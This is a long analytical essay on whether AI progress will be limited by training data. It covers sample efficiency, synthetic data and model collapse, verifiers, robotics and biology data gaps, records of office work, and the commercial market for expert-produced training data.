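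These examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it will be equally efficient in all of them. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games. EfficientZero V2 did three times as well as the human reference on the Atari game Crazy Climber, but on Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people. Forethought's claim that algorithms transfer better than trained networks is convincing. Forethought also expects them to need little data in messy real-world work, but nobody can test that until such an algorithm exists.

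The search would not require ever more data, because researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment. BabyLM works this way, with many teams comparing methods under the same small word limit. Forethought acknowledges that some improvements appear only in larger training runs, which use more compute and data. It thinks the need for larger runs could stop AI research from accelerating, but classes this problem as a shortage of compute.

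The historical record gives less support. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved, and Patel doubts it has improved much in recent years. Forethought is also unsure that training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as people are. Its forecast also relies on alternatives, including better in-context learning, data that models produce from a few real examples, and entirely new approaches to AI.

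The first AI systems to do AI research would need far more data than people to learn something new, which is the weakness they would be trying to fix. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A newly invented technique would have only a handful of papers, too few for a model that learns slowly to master it. Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax" and expects AI companies to address it by generating large numbers of examples. It predicts that the resulting delay will end once AI learns about as efficiently as people.

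AI has begun to carry out research on learning from less data. An autonomous system called Qiushi Engine produced the leading BabyLM model of September 2026. Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University set its goals and supplied two Nvidia H100 chips, and the system chose the methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results. In the final stage, it hid more of the words close to each target, so the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. Combined with a step to preserve existing skills, this beat ordinary further training by 0.12 to 0.15 points on the nine-measure average across two runs. The best published result from AI-run research on this benchmark is therefore still a very small step towards human efficiency.

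## Data produced by models

Developers can use existing models to generate more training data instead of waiting for a better learning algorithm. This synthetic data is already a normal part of the training data for large models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a training set of about 8.2 trillion tokens that includes text generated by the developer's own models and by other developers' open models.

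How far synthetic data can relieve a shortage depends on where its information comes from. A model can rewrite text that a person wrote, write something new that nobody checks, or attempt problems whose answers a program can check.

### Rewriting human text

The usual method is to give a model a web page and ask for the same content in another form, such as a list of questions and answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared many ways of doing this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half web text and half rewritten web text, and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. The model trained on the best ordinary web collection averaged 13.77.

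| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing in web text helped every time, though for mathematics problems the difference was within the variation between runs. Pages simply restated in the style of Wikipedia did worse than the best web collection. Some of the gain may come from practice with the tests' format. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a question-and-answer reading test, by almost 19 points, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene is likely to continue.

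Any knowledge that a rewriting model adds is probably not the main reason its data improves results, because a model with 27 billion parameters produced no better data than one with a billion. Variety seems to matter more. One model of 1.7 billion parameters followed the instructions for mathematics problems every time, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same words. Another wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its text was more varied, and models trained on it performed better.

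Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with five to ten times fewer training tokens. Rewritten text alone did not produce this reduction. The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have achieved part of the gain.

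*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) tested what happens when a developer runs out of text, which these savings in training time don't show. It trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 14 tests was 46.2% with 20 billion tokens of fresh web text and 45.5% with 10 billion tokens used twice. Replacing the second pass with another model's continuations of the web pages brought accuracy back to 46.2%. An equal mix of web text and DatologyAI's own rewritten text reached 50.4%.

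DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It also points out that the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that text. The same could be true of the rewritten pages.

While developing a much larger model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rewriting training text with repeating it (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). It trained an early version of the model on encyclopaedia text in three ways and tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. A single rewriting therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement, and variety for the rest. The team still rewrote each of its large collections at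 most twice, and it lists factual errors among the unsolved problems of using the method more widely.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate of how much human text can be replaced by rewriting existing documents. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, with as much compute as it could use. With the best weight decay and number of passes, the model reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much web text, and further versions would probably have added little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

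If a factor of 1.8 held at full scale, it would postpone the shortage by about eight months with datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, or 17 months with 1.5-fold growth. Rewriting also lowered the loss that a very large ensemble could reach, so its benefit adds to that of ensembling. But the rewriting model in these experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, came from a family that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the small model was trained on. The experiments therefore can't fully show how much of the benefit came from better use of the 200 million tokens and how much came from the rewriting model's own training.

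Rewriting could also let developers use text that they now throw away. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web dataset with rewritten versions of poor pages, the average score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Rewriting the high-quality pages instead gave 14.30, so good source text is still better. But the estimates of the effective stock assume that developers discard at least 60% of web text, and using some of it would add knowledge that the remaining pages may lack.

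### New text that nobody checks

A model can also write new documents from little more than a topic, and Kang and colleagues used one to write textbook chapters. Models trained only on these chapters did notably worse than those trained on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not. DatologyAI found that ordinary summaries of web pages were nearly as useful as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a much larger model. Much of the value of generated textbooks may therefore come from stating existing knowledge in fewer words.

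Training each model on the output of the one before can cause a more serious problem called model collapse, in which the models lose variety and accuracy.

Suppose a model is trained on ten people's heights and learns only their average and variance. It then generates ten heights to train a second model, which does the same for a third. The variance of ten values is on average nine-tenths that of the distribution they came from, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The expected variance therefore falls by a tenth with each generation.

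The last column of the table shows the expected variance if each model instead learns from the ten original heights and all the heights generated since.

| Generation | Previous model's output only | Original and all later heights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 59 | 86 |
| 10 | 35 | 85 |
| 20 | 12 | 85 |

In the first case the variance shrinks towards zero, and in the second it levels off at about 84. Keeping the old data limits the loss because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, so in generation t the variance falls by only 1/(10t²) of its value.

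Larger samples slow the decline. With samples of 1,000 heights, the variance would fall by only 0.1% per generation. But rare items can still disappear. If a phrase appears in one sentence in a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained without the phrase cannot pass it on. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model ends up assigning all its probability to a single token.

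Model collapse became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature*. In their set-up, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it, each model learned from its predecessor's output, and later models gradually lost information about the original data. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevented the collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the output of every earlier model to it.

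A newer study, *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), found a decline despite a continuing supply of new human text. The researchers trained small language models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole existing dataset, and they then added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100% in the first stage to about 15% in the last. The experiment is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because here each stage replaced the older human text with a model's version, and later stages replaced that version in turn.

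The study also tested a remedy. During training, the model ignored any token it already gave a probability above a set threshold, such as 90%. Models tend to be most confident about their own kind of text, so this reduces the influence of synthetic data without anyone having to identify it. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. Parker (2026), who covered the study in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* after *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it, notes that the method delays the decline but does not eliminate it.

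Training a model on its own output does not have to make it worse. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if a model trains on samples drawn exactly from its own distribution, the expected change to its parameters is zero. But developers often exclude unlikely words when they generate text and train on each answer more than once, and both practices make the model's predictions more confident.

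Researchers had a model of 1.7 billion parameters answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the 20% of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The variety of its answers, measured by their entropy, fell by 60% over four rounds. The variety stayed flat when the model trained only once on exact samples, but that result comes from a single run.

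Developers can avoid the worst outcome by keeping their archives of human text, even though about a tenth of web pages now show signs of AI writing. Avoiding a decline does not by itself make models better, though. A model trained on exact samples of its own output should not improve on average, so any improvement has to come from another source.

### Attempts that a verifier checks

Reinforcement learning improves a model by favouring the attempts that a verifier accepts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses compute to find good examples and then trains on them much as it would on web text.

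The compute needed to produce a correct solution depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model has 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and writes 10,000 tokens in each attempt. At two operations per active parameter for each token, an attempt takes about 10^15 FLOP. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 10^26 FLOP yields about a billion correct solutions containing 10 trillion tokens, nearly a third as many as in V4-Pro's pre-training dataset. If one in a million succeeds, the same amount of compute yields only 100,000 solutions.

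To learn from its own attempts at a problem, a model must already succeed some of the time. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, they receive the same score, and the model learns nothing about which was better. The most useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time, so developers need harder ones as it improves.

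Patel argues that this is why developers still need so many demonstrations by human experts, which raise the model's chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to begin. On this view, verifiers let developers get more out of human data but don't replace it. Compute also can't replace variety, since a model would learn much less from a billion solutions to the same thousand problems than from solutions to a million different ones. The cost of building those problems is a separate constraint.

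AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, because a game between two weak players still has a clear result. It played against copies of itself, so its opponent improved as it did and the games stayed at a useful level of difficulty. Unlike games, most kinds of work don't have an opponent that improves automatically with the learner.

Outside games, the best verifiers are in software and mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or check a formal proof. Developers can extend this approach by building artificial workplaces. The Kimi Team created simulated tools, tasks that use them, and ways to check whether the model had completed each task. For open-ended work, the team had the model judge its own answers against written criteria, which is a much weaker check because the model may make the same mistakes in judging an answer as in writing it.

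A verifier's errors matter most on the hardest problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of them are wrong. A verifier that works well on familiar problems can therefore produce poor training data on problems the model rarely solves, where new examples would be most valuable.

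Research on repeated training supports the same conclusion. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues in which an external verifier improved models at first, but the gains levelled off or reversed unless the verifier was perfectly reliable. A model's own confidence may not be a reliable substitute for a verifier. One theoretical analysis found that selecting confident answers prevents collapse, but another study found that selection can speed up collapse when the selected answers are biased. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, keeping only the more confident half of the model's answers made its overconfidence worse.

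### Whether a model can add information to its own data

A common objection to synthetic data is that a model cannot produce more information than it received. The objection rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

W is the part of the world a developer wants the model to cover, X is the data collected from it, and Y is anything computed from X alone. I(X; W) measures how much information X contains about W. Y can't contain more, because X is its only source of information about W.

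The theorem rules out some uses of synthetic data. A model can't discover the depth of a lake by writing about it if nobody has measured the depth and nothing in the data implies it. Generating more text would only add guesses. The same applies to a company's private prices or the side effects of an untested drug.

But the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to draw conclusions. In its terms, a page listing the rules of chess already contains everything about chess strategy, but a person who has read the rules still can't play like a grandmaster. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learner with limited computing power can learn from the results of a long calculation, even when those results follow entirely from what it already had. Epiplexity is the paper's term for the structure that such a learner can extract from data.

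They demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. A language model saw the starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under one rule the pattern was simple, and the model learned it quickly. Under another the result looked random, and the model made no progress. Under a third, the model kept improving with more compute as it found structure in the patterns. The three rules are about equally short and took the same computing to run. Computation can therefore create data worth learning from, but it doesn't always do so. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether that structure is useful for any particular task.

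A verifier adds information of this kind when it runs a program or checks a proof. The result may follow from facts the model already has, but the model had not worked it out. Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and much less when nearly every attempt fails. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. A verifier that observes the world can add more. If a laboratory tests a drug the model proposed, the result is a new measurement. The data then no longer comes from X alone, so the theorem no longer limits what the model can learn.

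A model can also produce useful training examples by reasoning for longer. It might use thousands of tokens to correctly answer a question that it would have got wrong in one step. Training on the finished answer teaches it to reach similar answers more directly. This works only if the longer reasoning is more reliable, so it is much safer with a verifier to check the answers.

Rewriting documents can help even without a stronger model. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a test of factual knowledge by training on its own rewritten versions of a limited set of documents. The facts came from the documents, and the rewriting helped the model learn them. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the information in the data but not how much of it a model learns.

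Mathematics is the clearest case of new knowledge without new observations. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof had been formalized in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. No human text contained the proof, although it follows from axioms that mathematicians have long accepted. A model's output can therefore include correct and important results that no person has written down.

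Such results could serve as training data of a quality that filtering the web could not have supplied. But they don't show how the model was trained. The Lean version came after the proof, so it confirms the result but is not evidence that a formal verifier guided the search. The results also don't show how much a later model would gain from training on such proofs.

### Data better than the best human work

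Most methods for improving data rely on knowledge that people already have. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily obtain this way. Examples include a recording of an expert demonstrating how to design an experiment, and a task that requires a model to rebuild a complex program that people wrote. Filtering removes text far below this ceiling and rewriting produces more text near it, but neither creates demonstrations better than those of the best experts.

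To surpass human expertise, an AI system would have to construct better examples itself. It might spend a long time on a single demonstration, then train a new model to produce work of that quality quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. For software, it would need tasks that require better programs than any that exist. Forethought expects creating such demonstrations and tasks to take more effort and compute than copying human expertise, so progress should slow once training data surpasses the human level.

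The slowdown could affect forecasts of algorithmic progress, which researchers often measure by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same ability. Forethought suspects that a large part of this progress comes from better data. If so, forecasts that extend the trend beyond human level depend on data continuing to improve as easily as it did when developers could collect it from people.

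Forethought still expects a delay rather than a stop, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. People already build reinforcement learning tasks on which models produce better examples than experts could. Data in many fields has also been approaching the best that humans can produce for some time. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect of this limit is probably small. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

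Forethought's forecast of continued acceleration assumes the same proportional delay at every step. The forecast is plausible for formal mathematics, where the program that checks a textbook exercise can also check a proof beyond any living mathematician. It is less plausible where people have to judge the work. As legal arguments or research plans go further beyond what experts understand, experts are likely to accept bad ones more often, which adds more wrong examples to the training data. Each step in those fields could be harder than the last unless checking improves as quickly as the models do. Some results, such as whether a research programme was worth pursuing, may also take years to become clear.

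## Knowledge that was never written down or published

Repeating text, improving algorithms and generating synthetic data all start from records that a developer already has, so they cannot supply a fact that those records neither contain nor imply. Suppose a press in a factory keeps jamming, and eight causes are equally likely given everything ever written about such machines. Only the night-shift operator knows which one it is. Even a perfect learner would guess correctly only one time in eight, however often it reread the manuals. Identifying the cause takes three yes-or-no answers (log₂ 8 = 3), which have to come from the operator or from tests on the press.

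Training data can also lack skills, which are often easier to deal with than missing facts because a model can practise a skill if a verifier can check its attempts. The difficult cases are facts about how particular things happen to be, and skills that nobody can test automatically.

### Automation at the speed of data collection

In a July 2026 essay, willdepue argued that AI developers inherited a "one-time civilizational subsidy" because people had spent decades putting their knowledge online for their own reasons. The web left out undocumented procedures and tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down. If pre-training and reinforcement learning can absorb almost any job once the data exists, willdepue argued, the economy will automate only as fast as developers can collect data about it. For physical work, willdepue expects the same course about three years behind office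 work.

The time needed to collect data for a job is the amount the learner needs divided by the amount developers can gather each month. The essay is mostly about how fast developers can gather data, but a better algorithm would also shorten the time by reducing the amount needed. willdepue replies that even unlimited efficiency can't replace data that doesn't exist. This is true, but with an efficient enough learner, the missing data might be three answers from a press operator instead of thousands of hours of recordings.

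Some of this knowledge may also disappear before anyone can use it. willdepue suggests persuading important companies to stop deleting their records now, even if AI developers aren't ready to buy them. If a company erases the only record of how its staff handled a rare dispute, developers can't buy it later.

### Robotics

Robotics had no equivalent of the web to start from. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that a training example usually pairs camera images and the robot's current state with the movement that came next, which the model learns to predict. To make these recordings, companies have often had people steer robots by remote control, or teleoperation. This takes up a worker and a robot for every hour recorded. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy, and only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. The company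 Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*

Companies have since found ways to record people without a robot. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes wearable devices that capture people's movements during everyday activities. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses recordings from handheld grippers, while Dyna Robotics uses first-person video. Nvidia adds head and hand tracking to such video (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

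| Company | Date | Hours of recordings | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | November 2025 | 270,000 | Wearable devices |
| Generalist | April 2026 | over 500,000 | Wearable devices |
| Xiaomi | July 2026 | over 100,000 | Handheld grippers |
| Dyna Robotics | August 2026 | over 1 million | First-person video |
| Nvidia | November 2026 | 1 million, with 100,000 released | First-person video with tracking |

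A million hours is about 170 years of waking life, or roughly ten times the waking time a person has had by age 18. At 30 tokens a second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues used for video, that is about 108 billion tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on about 300 times as many tokens of text.

More recordings make robots better. Xiaomi's researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on different amounts of gripper data, then gave each version the same further training on robots. They tested each version on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places it had not seen. The success rate was 26% with no gripper data, 53% with about 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000.

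*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* suggests that the amount of data is the main bottleneck, because adding data reduced prediction errors more than enlarging the model did. The robot tests support this less clearly, because doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised the success rate by six percentage points, while doubling the model from 5 to 10 billion parameters raised it by four.

Dyna Robotics tested a much wider range. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, its model's aggregate score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Each tenfold increase added an average of 11 points. If that continued, a score of 90% would take more than two billion hours of video, or a year of full-time recording by over a million people. But performance on a single task can improve suddenly. With 100,000 hours or less, the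 model never managed to turn a key in a lockbox. With a million, it succeeded 90% of the time.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that robotics is fundamentally a problem of algorithms, not hardware or data. People can learn to do useful work with today's robots after very little training, which he later put at a few hours. An algorithm that learned as well as people do could do the same, so in his view companies have to gather demonstrations in a thousand different homes only because they don't have such an algorithm.

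The human operators show that the robots' bodies are good enough for many jobs. The operators often work without a sense of touch, which suggests that it isn't always necessary. But an adult operator brings more than 100,000 waking hours of experience with objects to those few hours of practice. Robot models are beginning to learn in a similar way, with broad experience first and then brief training on a specific task. Generalist reports that its model reached 99% success on several simple tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each task. Its previous model averaged 64%, and a version with no pre-training averaged 19%. However, the model learns only one task from that hour of data, whereas a person who has learned the controls can attempt almost any task in the room.

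When Generalist had 270,000 hours of data, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* said that robotics was "no longer limited by data." The company then nearly doubled its collection in five months and partly credited the extra data for the next model's improvement. If the credit is deserved, data was still a limit. The new model also had more compute, better algorithms and reinforcement learning, so the jump from 64% to 99% doesn't show how much the data contributed.

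A robot model doesn't need a demonstration of every task on every machine. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although nobody had recorded those arms folding laundry. It succeeded as often as expert operators with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience did on their first attempt with the same arms. The model was also tested on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The model completed only part of the task by itself but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several sessions, the developers used these instructions, instead of many hours of demonstrations, to train the part of the system that plans each step, which significantly improved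 its performance without coaching.

Simulation can supply experience when engineers know the physics well enough. According to *robot startups are trying everything*, Figure had a virtual robot practise walking over millions of attempts, then transferred the model to a physical robot, which could also walk. Factory work often depends on details that are harder to simulate. BMW and the start-up mimic robotics trained a model on nearly 77 hours of industrial video. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) reports that, after two hours of guided demonstrations, their robot completed the final stage of arranging foam covers in a rack in 31 of 40 trials.

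Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that demonstration videos may show one success out of a hundred attempts. On RoboDojo, a broader test of 42 simulated tasks, Xiaomi's model did best of the ten compared but succeeded in only 14% of attempts, and in under 4% on open-ended instructions. These results fit both Patel's view and a shortage of data, because more data improves present methods but a much better algorithm might make most of it unnecessary. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that researchers still can't say which failures more data or larger models would fix and which need engineering on the particular robot.

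### Biology

A robot can learn from recordings of people who already know how to do a task, but in biology often nobody has the knowledge a model needs. AlphaFold 2, the program DeepMind used in 2020 to predict the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Much of this information follows in principle from the proteins' chemical sequences and the laws of physics, but nobody could do the calculation, so biologists had to measure the shapes before a model could learn to predict them.

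Much of what happens inside a cell has never been recorded. A commenter on willdepue's essay contrasts this with mathematics, where models can draw on an abundant digital literature. The commenter hopes that simulations of biological systems will produce new data, but adds that nobody can simulate a process they don't understand well enough to model. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so testing how every pair interacts in even one type of cell would be an enormous project. A better algorithm could predict many of the results from a few and choose the most informative experiments, but someone would still have to run those experiments.

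For some questions it is possible to calculate how much new data is needed. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000, and nothing known about its chemistry gives any warning. The probability that a trial with n patients includes no case is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n

This falls to 5% at about 30,000 patients. No learning algorithm can detect the harm in a trial where it never occurs. If the harm takes three years to appear, researchers also have to follow the patients for three years, however many chips they have. They could avoid this wait only if earlier experiments had shown enough about the mechanism for a model to predict the harm.

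Other gaps in laboratory data are small and specific to one laboratory. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that identifying the cells depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that training a separate model for every such detail wouldn't be worth the effort. The knowledge exists, and a colleague could pass it on through ordinary feedback. A model that learned from such feedback would close this gap, but it would still need the 30,000 patients.

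### Office work

Companies keep many finished documents but much less evidence of how people produced them. A financial spreadsheet, for example, leaves out the versions the analyst rejected and the phone call that settled an assumption. Forethought notes that OpenAI's Project Mercury has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such spreadsheets as training demonstrations.

Some of the knowledge missing from these files is in private emails and databases, which a developer could read with permission. Some appears only in what people do on their screens, which a recording would capture. But the reasons for a decision may be known only to the person who made it, so a complete recording might show an accountant rejecting an invoice without showing why. Data companies therefore also pay experts to explain their reasoning and write marking criteria.

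These purchases can be very narrow. *The data black hole at the center of AI* lists job advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and draft template market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In his earlier essay, he saw such narrow training as a sign that AI companies expected their models to remain poor at learning on the job, since employees don't practice every program before they are hired. He also gave the opposing explanation that teaching a common tool once during training is cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. That explains training on spreadsheets and web browsers, but not on skills that only one firm uses.

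Patel thinks people underestimate how much of a job consists of such skills, which vary between workers and from one day to the next. If he is right, a developer could learn what accountants generally do and still not know which client always pays late or whose approval a particular contract needs. A model that keeps learning after a firm installs it might pick up these details as a new employee does. A commenter on willdepue's essay suggests that such a model could learn inside the firm without passing anything back to its developer.

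### Recording a thousand people

Forethought thinks the records needed to automate most jobs could be gathered quickly. It imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years of experience

No person works for 333 years, so this would be more than enough for a learner as efficient as a human. Forethought guesses that once AI research has produced such a learner, AI systems would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year, though some owners may refuse to share their records.

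The estimate depends heavily on how efficient that learner is. The table shows how many people would have to record their work for four months to train a learner less efficient than a person, assuming a person needs two years of practice to do the job well. The bottom row uses the ratio of V4-Pro's training text to the words a person encounters by adulthood.

| Data needed, relative to a person | Experience needed | People recording for four months |
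|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 2,000 years | 6,000 |
| 10,000 times | 20,000 years | 60,000 |
| 165,000 times | 330,000 years | 990,000 |

A model with broad training might need much less data for each new job than these ratios suggest, as the robots that learned from an hour or two of demonstrations did. Recording 6,000 people per job would be expensive but possible for common occupations, while many occupations don't have 60,000 workers to record. If only 5,000 people did a job, all of them would have to record their work for four years to produce 20,000 years of experience.

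AI systems could gather some of this experience themselves. A commenter on Patel's December essay imagines tens of thousands of copies of a model working and pooling what they learn. Even if the model needed a thousand times as much data as a person, the copies together could master a job sooner than a person. The commenter excludes skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The same problem applies to any work where important events are rare.

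Recording more people also can't replace recording for longer. If 1,000 accountants record their work from January to April, they produce more than 300 years of experience, but none of it from December. A developer could keep recording for a full year or reconstruct the missing months from old files. But when a decision takes five years to succeed or fail, four months of recording will usually miss the outcome. Forethought itself makes an exception for skills specific to one role, which AI would have to learn more slowly by shadowing the only person who has them.

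The disagreement with willdepue is mainly about whether developers will automate jobs with today's methods before they find a learner as efficient as a person. If they do, each job will need a large data collection effort, which could set the pace. If they find the learner first, a few months of recordings would cover most of what people know how to do. Either way, they would still have to wait for results that no one has yet observed.

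### New techniques without textbooks

AI research can create gaps in AI training data. Forethought's "paradigm tax" arises because a new technique lacks the tutorials and code from which models learned the old ones. An AI system that matches human researchers on established methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it has just invented. The same could happen with a new programming language or a new way of organising research that makes the old practice tasks obsolete.

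People can invent a technique without understanding it deeply. Forethought points out that physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917. A company might even avoid a promising technique because its models would be worse at using it, which would narrow the search for improvements.

An AI company can produce the missing examples without anyone else's records. Suppose it wants a million documents of 2,000 tokens each about a new technique. A model with 49 billion active parameters could write them with about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 10^26 FLOP for a large training run. If the model also used a million tokens of reasoning to prepare each document, the total would be about 10^23 FLOP, or a thousandth of the training run.

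The harder part is making the documents correct and varied. For a new programming language, the model can write programs and keep those that run and pass their tests. For a new training method, researchers have to run experiments to find out when it works and when it fails. If each experiment took 10^20 FLOP, 100,000 of them would take 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the large run.

Better in-context learning would reduce the number of examples needed, because a model could study the original paper and its code while using the technique. Human researchers could also contribute explanations and corrections as long as they understood the work better than the models. AI companies can observe every failed attempt in their own laboratories and turn it into a new exercise, an advantage they lack in most other industries.

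## What data costs and who is allowed to use it

AI companies can generate examples of their own research methods, but they have to get most other data from outside. The argument that data limits only the companies fails if they can't buy what they need. Whether they can depends on prices and on what owners and courts allow.

### The market for expert work

Mercor, founded in 2023, pays doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to grade models' answers and supply other training data. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that the company's network has more than five million experts. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026.

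Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue (roughly one month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later, and to $3 billion by the end of October 2026. Actual sales in the first half of 2026 were $614 million, about 70% more than in the whole of 2025.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so they earned around $400 million in those six months.

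Mercor's growth overstates the growth of the whole market, because older companies were already selling a lot of data when Mercor was small. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI about $870 million. For 2026, willdepue estimates total sales by data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting what AI companies spend on collecting data themselves. This is one insider's estimate, with no breakdown. If it is right, the market has less than quadrupled since 2024, growing at most 1.9-fold a year.

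The essay forecasts a market of more than $100 billion a year by 2030, and also gives a more cautious figure of over ten times the present level, or $70 billion. To reach $100 billion, the market would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year for four years. The forecast therefore depends on the market continuing to grow as fast as it may have grown since 2024.

Chinese developers may add to the demand for training data. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win some of them as clients and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027. Investors have also valued a Chinese data vendor at $1 billion on only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. At that price, they were paying mostly for expected growth. The orders equal about 1% of Mercor's annualised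 revenue.

### Spending on data and spending on compute

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of three AI companies. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are partly projections, while its figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents those companies published when they listed their shares.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
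|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for running models | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | included above | 86 | 48 |
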